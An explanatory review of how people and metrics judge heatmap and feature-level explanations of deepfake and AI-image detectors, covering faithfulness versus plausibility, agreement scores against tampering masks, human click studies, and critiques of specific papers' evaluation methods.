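# Can people judge the quality of AI explanations? Human assessment of heatmaps and features, and how to validate it

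## What an explanation claims and what an assessor can judge

A deepfake detector is a model that takes an image or a video and outputs how likely it is to be manipulated or AI-generated. *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a function from videos to values between 0 and 1, where the value is the probability of "fake". The model learns which patterns to use from large collections of real and fake examples, rather than following rules that someone wrote down, so a score of 0.97 comes without a reason. An explanation is an attempt to provide one. It can be a heatmap, which is an overlay that scores each part of the image by its supposed importance to the output, a named cue such as misaligned teeth, or an internal feature of the model. Somebody then has to judge whether the explanation is good,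 which can mean several things.

People who have to act on a detector's score want reasons for it. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents, some of whom upload suspicious media to online detectors and get back a verdict with a percentage. Several did not understand how the tools calculated the percentage. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one of them asked. Another wanted the tool to pick out the frames in which the lips move wrongly, both to save time and to show those frames to her readers. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that connects fact-checkers with forensic experts, hears the same complaint about scores, and its paper *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) calls for tools that identify the specific moments and regions of manipulation.

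Platforms also have a legal reason. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires hosting services that remove or demote a user's post to give a statement of reasons, including the facts they relied on and any use of automated means. The Act does not require heatmaps, but Article 20 bars online platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone, so a member of staff has to make sense of the flag.

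Courts need even more. *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* (2025), a review of deepfake forensics, argues that a probability is not enough for a court, which needs a verifiable chain of evidence that identifies the manipulated regions. It extends the argument to newsrooms and moderators. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) treats the detector's output as one item in a package that also holds file hashes, logs and an account of the method's limits. American rule-makers have yet to decide what to require. A proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence went back for further study in June 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In the tests for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, detectors helped to confirm a suspicion but were not accurate enough for a definitive ruling, so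 users who cannot take a detector's score on trust need something they can check.

### How the main heatmap methods work

Most heatmap methods analyze a model that has already been trained. A gradient map shows, for each pixel, how much the model's score would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. Raw gradient maps are fine-grained and often noisy, so some variants smooth them. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over copies of the input with random noise added, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a black input to the real one.

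*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) moved the calculation from the pixels to the network's last convolutional layer. Units in this late layer respond to larger things, such as parts of objects, but still keep a rough position in the image. Each unit type produces a small map of activity, A<sub>k</sub>. Grad-CAM weights each map by α<sub>k</sub>, the average gradient of the score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which gives ReLU(Σ α<sub>k</sub>A<sub>k</sub>). The result is coarse. For the VGG network, it is a 14 by 14 grid stretched over the whole image, so a mouth may take up only a few cells.

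Occlusion needs no gradients. The experimenter covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the model again, and marks the patches that lower the score most when covered. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps were very similar to occlusion maps and took a small fraction of the computation.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which cuts an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of them and records the model's score for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the patches to those scores, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and the patches with the largest positive weights become the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the input's features, usually patches in the case of images. Each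 feature's share is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average change in the output when the feature is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

These procedures measure slightly different things. A detector may respond to a tiny change in brightness but hardly at all to a grey patch, or the reverse, so two correctly computed maps can disagree about the same score. Each map still describes the model, which is easy to forget because the map lies on top of the image.

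### Where, and what

Heatmaps work at the visual level. They show where the evidence is, but not what mattered about that area. A red patch over the mouth is equally consistent with blurred teeth and with a trace of resampling that no eye could see. Feature-level explanations identify the property, measurement or internal unit that carries the evidence.

Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) give an example of the second kind in *Why Fake?*. They object that localisation methods often just highlight the whole face. They instead took a detector trained on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated face videos, and decomposed the activity of one late layer into 16 directions, which they call concepts. Six of these consistently pushed the output towards "fake". One of the six lay mostly on the neck and had no measurable overlap with the face when compared with an automatic labelling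 of facial parts. Few people would have guessed that cue, and a heatmap over the whole head would not have singled it out.

The "where" question does not always have an answer. Every pixel is synthetic if a generator produced the entire picture, and an authentic picture has no manipulated region to point to. For example, when a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake, the forensic experts working with WITNESS confirmed that it was real but, as anlen and Wojciak report, found it hard to produce evidence for the absence of manipulation.

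Papers use these labels differently. *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* sorts explanations by method, into forensic traces, model-centred techniques, and reports in words. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) distinguishes explainability, which gives users reasons they can follow without examining the system's internals, from interpretability, which involves examining those internals and mostly serves developers. Its sample explanation, that a recording is fake because it came from a particular voice-conversion algorithm and a particular source speaker, names properties of the recording but no location in it. Some tools fit more than one label. *ProtoExplorer* (2023), built with and for forensic video experts, uses prototypes, which are learned examples that the model compares with new footage, and these carry information about both place and time. The word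 "feature" is also ambiguous, since in SHAP a feature can be a patch of the image.

### Four questions

Suppose a heatmap highlights the mouth in an image. A moderator will naturally conclude both that somebody altered the mouth and that the detector gave its score because of the mouth. The first claim is about the image and the second is about the model, and either can be true without the other. Whether each claim is true, how the moderator reacts to the map, and whether the map helps with actual work are four separate questions that people often confuse.

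| Question | Term | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation acceptable? | Acceptability | Whether an assessor finds it clear, convincing or satisfactory |
| Is it right about the image? | Plausibility | How well it matches what people regard as good evidence for the verdict |
| Is it right about the model? | Faithfulness | How well it reflects what actually drove the output |
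| Does it help? | Usefulness | Whether people given it do a stated task better than people without it |

The terms plausibility and faithfulness come from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) ties plausibility to coherence with human reasoning. Both definitions of plausibility are broader than the one in the table, which causes problems in practice. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers measure plausibility either by comparing the model's highlights with highlights people drew or by asking people what they think of the explanation. The comparison tests whether the explanation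 points to the evidence people would choose. Asking for opinions may measure only whether the explanation looks tidy, which is better called acceptability.

Plausibility is also not quite the same as truth about the image, because people can be wrong about what counts as evidence. Where a tampering mask (a map of the pixels that an editor changed) exists, researchers can use it to correct these errors.

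### One altered mouth

An invented case shows how the four can differ. Somebody edits a photograph of a politician so that her closed mouth is open in a shout, then saves the file with heavier compression. The detector gives it a score of 0.97. Unknown to the moderator, nearly all the fakes in the detector's training data had gone through an extra round of compression and the real pictures had not, so the detector responds to compression. A cue like this, which goes with the label in the data but has nothing to do with the task, is called a shortcut. Real detectors have relied on file format in much the same way. The heatmap highlights the mouth, but it comes from a separate module, which its makers trained on faces where people had marked the suspicious parts.

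The map is acceptable because the moderator finds it clear and convincing. It is also plausible, since anyone would look at the mouth, and in this case a tampering mask would mark the same area. But it is not faithful, because it misidentifies what the detector relies on. If the original mouth is pasted back in and the compression is kept, the score stays near 0.97, whereas if the edited picture is saved with light compression, the score collapses. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still not faithful, if the model reached the same conclusion by another route.

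The map helps the moderator find the edit, but it does harm when they decide how far to trust the detector. Messaging apps and social platforms routinely recompress the images people send. If an untouched photograph arrives that way the next day and the detector flags it, the module will highlight the mouth again, and the moderator will have learned to believe it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a similar situation in court, where a judge takes an explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

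Replacing the module with a method that does probe the detector might not be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. LIME would have the same problem if the detector relied on compression across the whole file, but it would still rank some patches above others and give the viewer a map.

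In the reverse case, the photograph is the same, but another detector responds to the wall behind the politician because most of the fakes in its training data came from one studio. The heatmap marks the wall, so it is faithful to the detector. The moderator finds it baffling, and it is wrong about where the image was altered, since nobody touched the wall. But for whoever has to decide whether to deploy this detector, it is more useful than the plausible map of the mouth.

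Ribeiro and colleagues ran an experiment with maps that truthfully showed a classifier's flaw. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and confirmed on 60 more that it was in effect detecting snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME maps. Before seeing the maps, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The shift is large and in the right direction, but the sample is small and every student had taken a machine learning course. No comparison group took a second look at the pictures without maps, so some of the change may come from having longer to think. The students were also judging the classifier rather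 than the maps, whose accuracy they took for granted and had little to check against beyond the two misclassified animals. The experimenters knew that snow was the cue because they had chosen the training photographs to make it one.

### What looking can settle

Acceptability is the easiest to judge because the assessor's reaction is itself the evidence, although another audience may react differently. The *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) asks entrants for two explanations of every verdict, a detailed one for technical users and a simplified one for everyone else.

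An assessor can also judge plausibility by looking, because this only requires comparing the explanation with their own sense of the evidence. How much that judgment reveals about the image depends on whether the alteration is visible. A fact-checker interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that the extra fingers and waxy textures of early generated images have become less reliable signs of a fake. When people can't see an alteration, they are likely to rely on their expectations of where fakes go wrong, and their ratings will then mostly reflect those expectations.

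An assessor cannot judge faithfulness just by looking at a heatmap, because a detector that responds to mouths and one that responds to compression can produce the same heatmap for the same picture. Baldassarre and colleagues regard faithfulness as necessary but point out that faithful heatmaps can still look noisy and uninformative. Faithfulness is hard to establish even with full access to a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem, because the decision process is not directly observable and the available proxies rest on different assumptions. An assessor who can edit the picture and run the detector again is in a much better position, but their judgement then rests mainly on the results of that experiment.

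Judging usefulness also requires an experiment that compares people who have the explanation with people who do not, because assessors may say they feel helped even when the explanation makes no difference. The effect can also differ between groups. Warren and colleagues cite a study of a disinformation detector in which written explanations made laypeople, but not journalists, better at identifying false information.

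## Agreement between heatmaps and known tampering regions

A heatmap for a forged image can be checked against the pixels that were changed. A researcher who made the forgery, or who has the original to compare it with, can mark those pixels in a tampering mask and score the heatmap against it without asking for anyone's opinion. Most image classifiers offer no such reference. When a model labels a photograph "wolf", the ears, fur and snout all look like reasonable evidence, and nobody can say which pixels ought to count.

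Some recent work still relies on visual inspection. *Look Before You Judge* (2026) presents a method that selects suspicious regions before the model gives its verdict. The paper checks those regions by showing examples and noting that they often cover the manipulated edges of faces, but this doesn't show how often the regions miss the manipulation.

### Pasting one fake part into a real face

A face swap usually replaces most of the face, so even a vague heatmap can overlap the tampered region. Baldassarre and colleagues made that region smaller by building videos in which only one part of the face is fake.

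1. They took a real video and a fake made from it, with every frame lined up. To keep the two aligned, they ran the face detector on the real video and applied the same crop to the fake. Few pairs were usable: 230 fakes of 100 real videos from the DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC), and 107 fakes of 37 real videos from a second collection, DFD.
2. They ran a face parser, a model that labels each pixel as eyes, nose, mouth and so on, over the real video.
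3. They chose one part, copied the fake's pixels for that part, and kept the real video's pixels everywhere else. In symbols, the new video v<sub>p</sub> equals the fake v<sub>F</sub> wherever the parser's label is p, and equals the real video v<sub>R</sub> elsewhere. Doing this for the eyes, the nose and the mouth gave three test videos per fake.
4. They ran the detector on each test video, computed a SmoothGrad heatmap, and compared it with the outline of the pasted part.

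This mask is unusually exact because everything outside the pasted part is real footage, so the generator cannot have left a trace there. But a detector may react to the edge of the pasted part rather than to the fake mouth inside it. The paper also reports detection results only for ordinary videos, so it is unclear how often the detectors still flagged a face with a single fake part.

### What each score counts

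Researchers score agreement in several ways, and an invented example shows how much the scores can differ. A picture has 100 cells, and an edit covers 10 of them. The heatmap assigns 0.08 to each of 5 edited cells, 0.04 to each of 15 unedited cells, and none to the rest, for a total of 1.

| Score | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (intersection over union, IoU) | Cells that are both highlighted and edited, divided by cells that are either | 5/25 = 0.20 |
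| Heat mass inside the mask | Heat on edited cells, divided by all heat | 5 × 0.08 = 0.40 |
| Precision in the top five | Share of the five hottest cells that lie in the mask | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| Pointing game | Whether the hottest cell lies in the mask | Hit |
| Pixel average precision | Precision at each heat level from the top down, weighted by the share of edited cells that the level adds | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 |

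For the last score, the hottest level covers half of the edited cells and nothing else, so its precision is 1.0. The next level adds only unedited cells. The other half of the edited cells have no heat, so they are included only when all 100 cells are counted, where precision is 0.1.

So the same map scores perfectly on precision among the top pixels and poorly on overlap. One paper could truthfully report that the hottest cells all fall on the edit, and another that the map misses half the edit and most of its heat lies elsewhere. Precision among the top pixels is more useful to a moderator who wants to know where to look first, while overlap suits someone who needs the outline of the edit.

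Overlap also depends on the cut-off for how hot a cell must be to count as highlighted. In the table, any heat is enough. With a cut-off of 0.05, only the five hottest cells count, and the overlap rises from 0.20 to 0.50 for the same map. Baldassarre and colleagues avoided overlap for this reason and reported heat mass inside the mask and precision among the top 100 pixels.

Some papers report a "mean IoU", which can hide even more. One common version of the mean includes the background, the overlap between unhighlighted and unedited cells. Here the background overlap is 75/95, or 0.79, which raises the mean to 0.49, while a blank heatmap would get 0.45.

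On real data, too, the best map depends on the choice of score. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) scored 18 maps on 200 locally edited photographs from online product reviews. A map that combined three region-based methods had the highest pixel average precision. Occlusion had the highest heat mass inside the mask, at 0.287, but its pixel average precision was only 0.256, while several other maps exceeded 0.35. Among the maps that covered all 200 photographs, a plain edge map of the picture, made without the detector, scored highest in the pointing game.

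### Edits near the middle

People tend to put the subject of a photograph near the middle, and the subject is often what a forger wants to change. A heatmap can therefore score well by marking the centre of every picture. On a 10 by 10 grid, if a blob covers the central 4 by 4 cells and an edit covers the central 6 by 6, all of the blob's heat falls inside the edited area, so its precision is 1.0 and its overlap is 16/36, or 0.44. A 6 by 6 edit in a corner still covers 9 of the blob's 16 cells, because an edit that large reaches the middle from anywhere on the grid. A 2 by 2 edit in a corner covers none of them.

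Kuturin and colleagues found this pattern in their photographs, where a central blob matched the best map overall on pixel average precision. The blob scored 0.925 against the map's 0.743 on the eight largest edits, but 0.290 against 0.336 on the 58 small ones. Eight pictures is a very small sample, but the difference is in the direction the geometry predicts. This problem especially affects face detectors because they usually work on a crop centred on the face.

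### What the part-swap test found

Baldassarre and colleagues trained their detectors on about 19,000 real and 100,000 fake videos from DFDC. The baseline was S3D, a convolutional network for video. They tried four changes to its training and also tried a vision transformer, MViT. The table gives the DFDC results, averaged over three training runs. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake video above a random real one, so guessing gives 50%.

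| Detector | AUC | Heat mass inside | Precision in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3D baseline | 89.0% | 17.4% | 29.4% |
| S3D, training videos smoothed with a bilateral filter | 54.2% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| S3D, training videos smoothed with a Gaussian blur | 81.8% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| S3D, penalty for uneven activity inside the network | 87.4% | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| S3D, random patches blurred during training | 87.2% | 17.8% | 30.5% |
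| MViT | 96.4% | 22.1% | 36.0% |

The best detector also had the best agreement. The paper describes MViT as placing "most of the heatmap inside the ground-truth mask", but the reported figure is only 22.1%. The detector trained on bilaterally filtered videos could barely tell real from fake, yet its maps still put 12.2% of their heat inside the mask. That figure is the closest the study has to a lower reference point, because it has no control map and does not report how much of the frame the masks cover. The baseline's 17.4% is a modest gain over it.

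The two scores disagree here as well. The penalty for uneven activity raised precision in the top 100 by five points but barely changed the heat mass inside the tampered region. Both results can be accurate, since a 64-frame clip contains about 3.2 million pixels and the precision score uses only 100 of them. On DFD, which none of the detectors had trained on, MViT still led the baseline in heat mass, 20.4% to 17.1%, but its lead in precision shrank to about one point.

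A heatmap that ignores the detector and always spreads its heat over the eyes, nose and mouth sets a tougher standard than the floor. Its heat on the three parts adds up to 100%, so its average heat mass inside over the three test videos is 33%, however it divides the heat. Every detector in the study scored lower. A fixed map also cannot average more than 33% on precision in the top 100. Only two results exceeded that limit (36.0% and 34.5%, both in the table above), and they did so by less than the standard deviation across training runs.

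The averages therefore do not show that the heat moved when the fake part moved. It may have, since a map could follow the fake part and still have most of its heat on the cheeks and the background. The videos could be used to test this directly, by comparing the heat on the mouth when the mouth is fake with the heat on the mouth when only the eyes are fake. A fixed tendency to highlight mouths would not affect the difference between the two.

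Baldassarre and colleagues also measured how the heatmaps look. They scored smoothness by the differences between neighbouring pixels, compactness by how widely the heat spreads around its average position, and sparsity by the Gini index, a measure of inequality. MViT's maps were the smoothest and the sparsest. None of these scores depends on where the heat is, so a small, smooth patch on the forehead would score well on all three even if the tampering was elsewhere.

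### Four displays of the same heat

The same paper tested four ways of tidying up its heatmaps for viewers. The first clips extreme values and smooths the map. The second draws an ellipse around the heat in each frame, the third marks separate blobs, and the fourth colours each facial part by the total heat within it. Each of the 34 participants saw ten videos with the four displays in random order, and rated each display from 0 (no help in detecting the deepfake) to 5 (made detection easy). The researchers subtracted each person's average rating to correct for some people rating more generously than others.

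Participants preferred the more structured displays and liked the coloured facial parts best. This is evidence about which displays people find acceptable. Participants saw the displays next to both the real and the fake video, so they didn't have to detect anything, and a rating of "easy" records their impression that a display helped. The preferred display also looks tidier than the heatmap, since it can colour an entire nose when the heatmap highlighted only part of it. Baldassarre and colleagues say that their scores still need an extensive comparison with human preferences. They also note that people were generally dissatisfied when the detector performed poorly, whichever display they saw.

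### How a loose criterion produces 82%

A single figure for agreement can depend heavily on how agreement is counted. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (Aribe, 2025) describes a system that combines neural networks with forensic measurements of noise, compression and frequency, and returns a Grad-CAM map and a forensic heatmap. According to the abstract, these maps overlapped with the manipulated regions in 82 per cent of cases.

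Of 500 fakes that the detector had classified correctly, 410 passed. A fake passed if at least one of its two maps reached an overlap of 0.3 with the mask, which the paper calls meaningful alignment. This threshold is not demanding. If the highlighted area and the mask are the same size, a map passes with 46% of its highlighted area on the edit.

Counting a fake as a success when either map passes raises the figure further. If the two maps succeeded independently, each would need to pass only 58% of the time to reach 82% together, and if they never succeeded on the same fake, 41% each would be enough. Aribe reports only the combined rate, which matters because the forensic heatmap comes from measurements of the image. When that map is the one that passes, the result doesn't show what drove the detector's score, yet the paper concludes that the framework's attention is "consistently directed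 toward manipulated areas".

Leaving out the fakes that the detector missed also raises the pass rate. The detector caught 81% of the fakes in Celeb-DF v2, one of the two collections that supplied the masks. If the maps for 82% of those fakes passed, about 66% of all the fakes would have both a correct verdict and a passing map. Kuturin and colleagues' detector flagged only 75 of the 200 edited photographs. When they scored every miss as zero, the best map's pixel average precision fell from 0.466 to 0.200.

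Aribe's cut-off, the "top 20 per cent activation level", could mean either the hottest fifth of the pixels or the pixels with at least 80% of the maximum heat. In the 100-cell example, the first reading gives an overlap of 0.20, which fails, and the second gives 0.50, which passes. The study also has no control map, and the central blob described earlier would pass with an overlap of 0.44. The 82% may still reflect some real agreement, but we can't tell how much without a control.

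### How exact the masks are

Part-swapping gives an exact mask because the researcher pastes the pixels. Other masks are less certain. An editing tool's mask records the intended region of the edit, but tools often change pixels outside it. With one of the three tools Kuturin and colleagues used, about a third of the changed area typically lay outside the mask.

If the original picture exists, researchers can subtract it from the edited one, but they still have to turn the differences into a region. *Multi-spectral Class Center Network for Face Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2023) describes a typical procedure for faces. The differences are scattered, so the procedure thickens them, wraps them twice in a convex outline, trims the edge and blurs the result. These steps produce a mask that includes pixels nobody changed.

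Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, had people check masks of this kind. The edits came from an instruction-based editor, which changes a photograph in response to a sentence such as "remove the sign". Two reviewers examined each of 200 masks and rated 33.5% as fully acceptable, 51.0% as partly acceptable and 15.5% as unacceptable. The partly acceptable masks usually spilled beyond the edit or left some of it out. The reviewers agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.705, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Masks for local edits were at least partly acceptable in 69% of ratings, against 89% for edits to larger regions. The masks are therefore less reliable for small local edits, where a central blob does badly and an agreement score is most informative.

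*ManipShield* (2025) instead counts only changes in visible content as manipulation, because editing can alter pixels all over the picture. Annotators draw boxes around these changes, which makes the boxes better at marking what a viewer would care about but less accurate about which pixels changed.

One remedy is to repeat the scoring with a second kind of mask. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) tests localisers, models trained to mark the edited pixels, and finds that they do worse on edits that look plausible than on edits that look odd. Because its main masks depend on the editing instruction, it also rescores nine localisers against masks made only from colour differences between the original and the edited picture. The gap appears again, which shows that the finding does not depend on one way of making masks, although neither kind of mask is exact.

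### Whether the mask is the right explanation

Baldassarre and colleagues treat the mask as the correct explanation because, they argue, someone who asks why a video is fake expects to see the visible manipulation and not some natural-looking feature. They accept that people and detectors may look elsewhere in the video, for instance at frowning eyes above a smiling mouth. Their argument is convincing for a fact-checker who has to show readers what somebody altered. But it doesn't establish that the mask matches what the detector used, which is what a heatmap is supposed to show.

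Even as a description of the image, a mask can leave out half of the evidence. In their example, the smile is suspicious only because it doesn't match the eyes. The mask covers only the smile, so a heatmap that divided its heat equally between the smile and the eyes would have only half its heat inside the mask, even though it showed the mismatch that reveals the fake. The same problem arises when a pasted object's shadow falls in a different direction from all the others.

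Scores against a mask also mean little for fully generated and authentic pictures. When the mask covers the whole image, any heatmap gets a perfect score on precision, heat mass and pointing, and overlap measures only how much of the picture it highlights. When the mask is empty, every highlighted pixel is an error. Many edits now fall between these cases. Nguyen and colleagues point out that instruction-based editors regenerate the entire image, even when the only visible change is a missing sign.

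Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*, make a related objection to using masks as training labels. Many image editors use diffusion models, which compress and rebuild the whole picture and can leave faint traces well beyond the region the user selected. Training on the mask teaches a localiser to treat those traces as authentic. In one example, a localiser trained this way marked only an object-shaped region of a fully synthetic picture as fake. Agreement that comes from training on masks can also fail to carry over to other generators. In their tests, the localiser MaskCLIP reached an average overlap of 68.6% on edits by the generator it had trained on, but 14.8% on edits by another, Flux.1.

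The most serious objection is that many detectors do not rely on the edited region. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that one detector was 94.2% accurate on whole pictures and 94.9% accurate when given only the unedited background. It also flagged 91% of authentic photographs that had only been passed through an editing model's autoencoder, the component that compresses and rebuilds the image. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) tested another detector, B-Free, on pictures in which an object had been added or removed and on the same pictures unedited but rebuilt by an autoencoder. The AUC was 0.113, which means that B-Free rated the unedited picture as more artificial in almost nine out of ten comparisons.

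For such detectors, a heatmap that matches the mask probably misrepresents what the model relies on, so a faithful heatmap would score badly. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to detect edits and draw boxes around them. It reached an AUC of 93.1%, but its boxes had an average overlap of 16.4% with the masks. For 65% of the edits it detected, it drew the box around the whole image. Such a box doesn't show where the edit is, but it may accurately describe the evidence, because their further tests showed that the model responded mainly to a trace that the editor leaves across the entire picture.

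Nebioglu and colleagues also tested whether agreement falls when a detector stops working. On edited pictures that carried the background trace, a ResNet-50 network was 97.3% accurate and its Grad-CAM maps had a mean IoU of 0.451 with the masks. On pictures with the same edits but without the trace, its accuracy fell to 55.7%, close to guessing, while the mean IoU rose slightly to 0.463. They do not say whether the mean includes the background, which would make it slow to change. But the other three networks they trained show the same pattern, in which accuracy fell sharply and agreement barely changed.

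## Agreement between heatmaps and the places people point to

A fully generated picture has no tampering mask to score a heatmap against, so researchers have often used marks made by people instead. They ask participants to mark the parts that make the picture look generated, then compare the heatmap with those marks. The participants never see the heatmap, so a tidy appearance can't sway them, but agreement with their marks still measures only plausibility.

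### One hundred people and 52 fakes

Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, showed a total of 52 fake pictures from DALL-E 2, SDXL, Midjourney and Flux.1 to 100 people aged 18 to 50. Participants clicked on one or two points where they thought they saw traces of AI generation, and wrote down why. They did not have to decide whether a picture was fake, and anyone who saw nothing wrong would have had to guess where to click.

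The researchers then built a human map for each picture. They added a fixed amount of heat in a circle around every click, so places that many people clicked became hotter, and rescaled the result. They trained four detectors and ran 16 heatmap methods on them. To compare a heatmap m with a human map h, they used cosine similarity, Σhm / √(Σh² · Σm²), which is 1 when both maps distribute heat the same way and 0 when they share no heat. They treated the method with the highest similarity as the one people would understand best.

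Heatmaps and participants' clicks agreed most on pictures without people. When a picture contained a person, participants clicked mostly on faces and hands, and they clicked on the face even more if the person was a celebrity. Those clicks may reflect where people habitually look as much as where the flaws are. Agreement was also higher for Midjourney than for DALL-E 2, although Poletti and colleagues consider Midjourney's pictures the most realistic. This is surprising if people and detectors use the same flaws, since flaws should be easier to find in cruder pictures. The researchers' explanation is that the flaws people notice most in the cruder pictures are not the ones the detectors respond to.

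They also sorted the written reasons into 12 categories and built a separate human map for each from the clicks that came with that reason. Agreement fell, and the best score from any combination of method and detector was 0.18 for clicks about unnatural backgrounds, 0.38 for texture and detail, and 0.43 for celebrities behaving oddly. When they pooled the categories into two groups, the scores were 0.47 for visual quality and 0.46 for realism of content. They infer that detectors combine many low-level features rather than picking out single concepts that a person could name.

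That may be true, but the scores would probably have fallen anyway. Splitting the clicks leaves fewer in each map, and cosine similarity depends on how much of the picture the marks cover. If the marks evenly cover a fraction f of the picture, a flat heatmap scores √f, which is 0.47 when they cover 22% of the picture and 0.18 when they cover 3%. The study has no control map, so it is hard to tell how much of any score it reports reflects the detector.

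### The circle around a click

A click is a single point, so the researcher has to decide how large an area it stands for. This choice can determine which heatmap method agrees best with people's clicks.

Suppose someone clicks on a flaw in a picture divided into small cells. One method produces a sharp map that covers 4 cells around the click, and another a broad map that covers 25. If the circle drawn around the click covers 9 cells, the sharp map scores 0.67 and the broad map 0.60. If the circle covers 16 cells, the same maps score 0.50 and 0.80. A large circle therefore favours coarse methods such as Grad-CAM, and a small one favours methods that produce scattered points.

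Poletti and colleagues also skewed the human maps by an exponential factor. The paper gives no formula, but this kind of scaling usually fades the places that few people clicked relative to the most popular ones, which again favours sharper heatmaps. They tried various settings and chose a radius of 8.8% of the image size and a scaling factor of 3, because these values favoured individual methods the least. However, a setting that treats the methods evenly may not describe people accurately. The right radius depends on how precisely people point, which researchers can measure by having several people mark the same flaw.

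### How far two annotators agree

Hondru, Hogea and colleagues (2025) made this kind of measurement for video in *ExDDV*. Their dataset has 5,369 videos, 1,000 of them real. Two paid annotators divided the work, clicking on flaws while each fake played (21,282 clicks in total) and describing the flaws in words. They also rated each fake as easy, medium or hard. A fake was hard if the annotator had to watch it at least twice or compare it with the real video, which the software could play alongside.

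Both annotators marked the same 100 deepfake videos. The main agreement figure, 0.6238, is the average similarity of their written descriptions, measured by Sentence-BERT, a model that represents sentences as vectors so they can be compared. Hondru and colleagues say this figure confirms the quality of the annotations. But it is not corrected for chance, and descriptions of two unrelated deepfakes might also score well if both mention a distorted mouth. Comparing descriptions of different videos would have shown how much similarity to expect by chance.

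About 80% of the clicks matched within a window of 50 by 50 pixels when timing did not matter, but only 35% matched when they also had to fall within about a second of each other. With a window of 100 by 100 pixels and four seconds, 76% matched. These figures are not corrected for chance either. The only corrected figure is a kappa of 0.59 for the difficulty ratings, which shows moderate agreement.

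A fake can have several flaws, so disagreement doesn't always mean that somebody was wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models give, makes the same objection to scoring an explanation by how close it is to a single human explanation. It adds that people's ability to judge an explanation depends on their expertise.

*Measuring Human–Model Alignment of Post-hoc Deepfake Evidence under Controlled Compression*, a bachelor's thesis by Semenova (2026), used the ExDDV clicks to test a detector called GenD. Semenova divided each frame into 49 cells, blurred one cell at a time and recorded how much the detector's score changed. On 1,245 frames from FaceForensics++, the clicked cell was among the most sensitive fifth of cells 81.3% of the time, compared with about 20% for cells picked at random. When Semenova shuffled the clicks between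 frames, the rate was still 63.8%. Most of the apparent agreement therefore arose because annotators tended to click the same part of the frame that the detector was most sensitive to, presumably the face.

The remaining gap of 17.5 points is evidence that GenD is sensitive to some of the flaws people see, but it doesn't show that those flaws made GenD call the frames fake. GenD called only 35.9% of the frames fake, and the maps record how far the score moved but not in which direction, so a sensitive cell may have pushed the score towards "real".

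### Should plausibility come first?

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because heatmaps are meant for people to interpret. Their method is for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how much each patch should draw on every other. Heatmaps made from these attention weights are noisy, so Ayyar and colleagues keep only the weights that stand out from the average. They then compare the maps with where people looked in 284 photographs of Mexican buildings while identifying the architectural style, and with where people pointed with a mouse in 1,000 everyday scenes.

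They also tested faithfulness by measuring how the model's output changed as they removed pixels in order of importance, and the results offer some support for their view. On the building photographs, their best map and a rival method, AttnLRP, did about equally well on one such test (0.92 and 0.90), but their map was much better at picking out the places where people had looked (AUC 0.81 against 0.62). If two maps are equally faithful, it makes sense to show people the one that is easier to follow, but this doesn't justify choosing a plausible map over a more faithful one.

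The objection to going further is that people's marks contain no information about the model, since researchers could collect them all before anyone had built it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that human prior knowledge is independent of the model, whose real mechanism may not look plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* adds that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was right, and it calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

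The task matters too. Architectural styles are defined by visible features, so the places where people look are a reasonable guide to what a good classifier should use. But deepfake detectors can use compression traces and other cues that people cannot see and so cannot mark.

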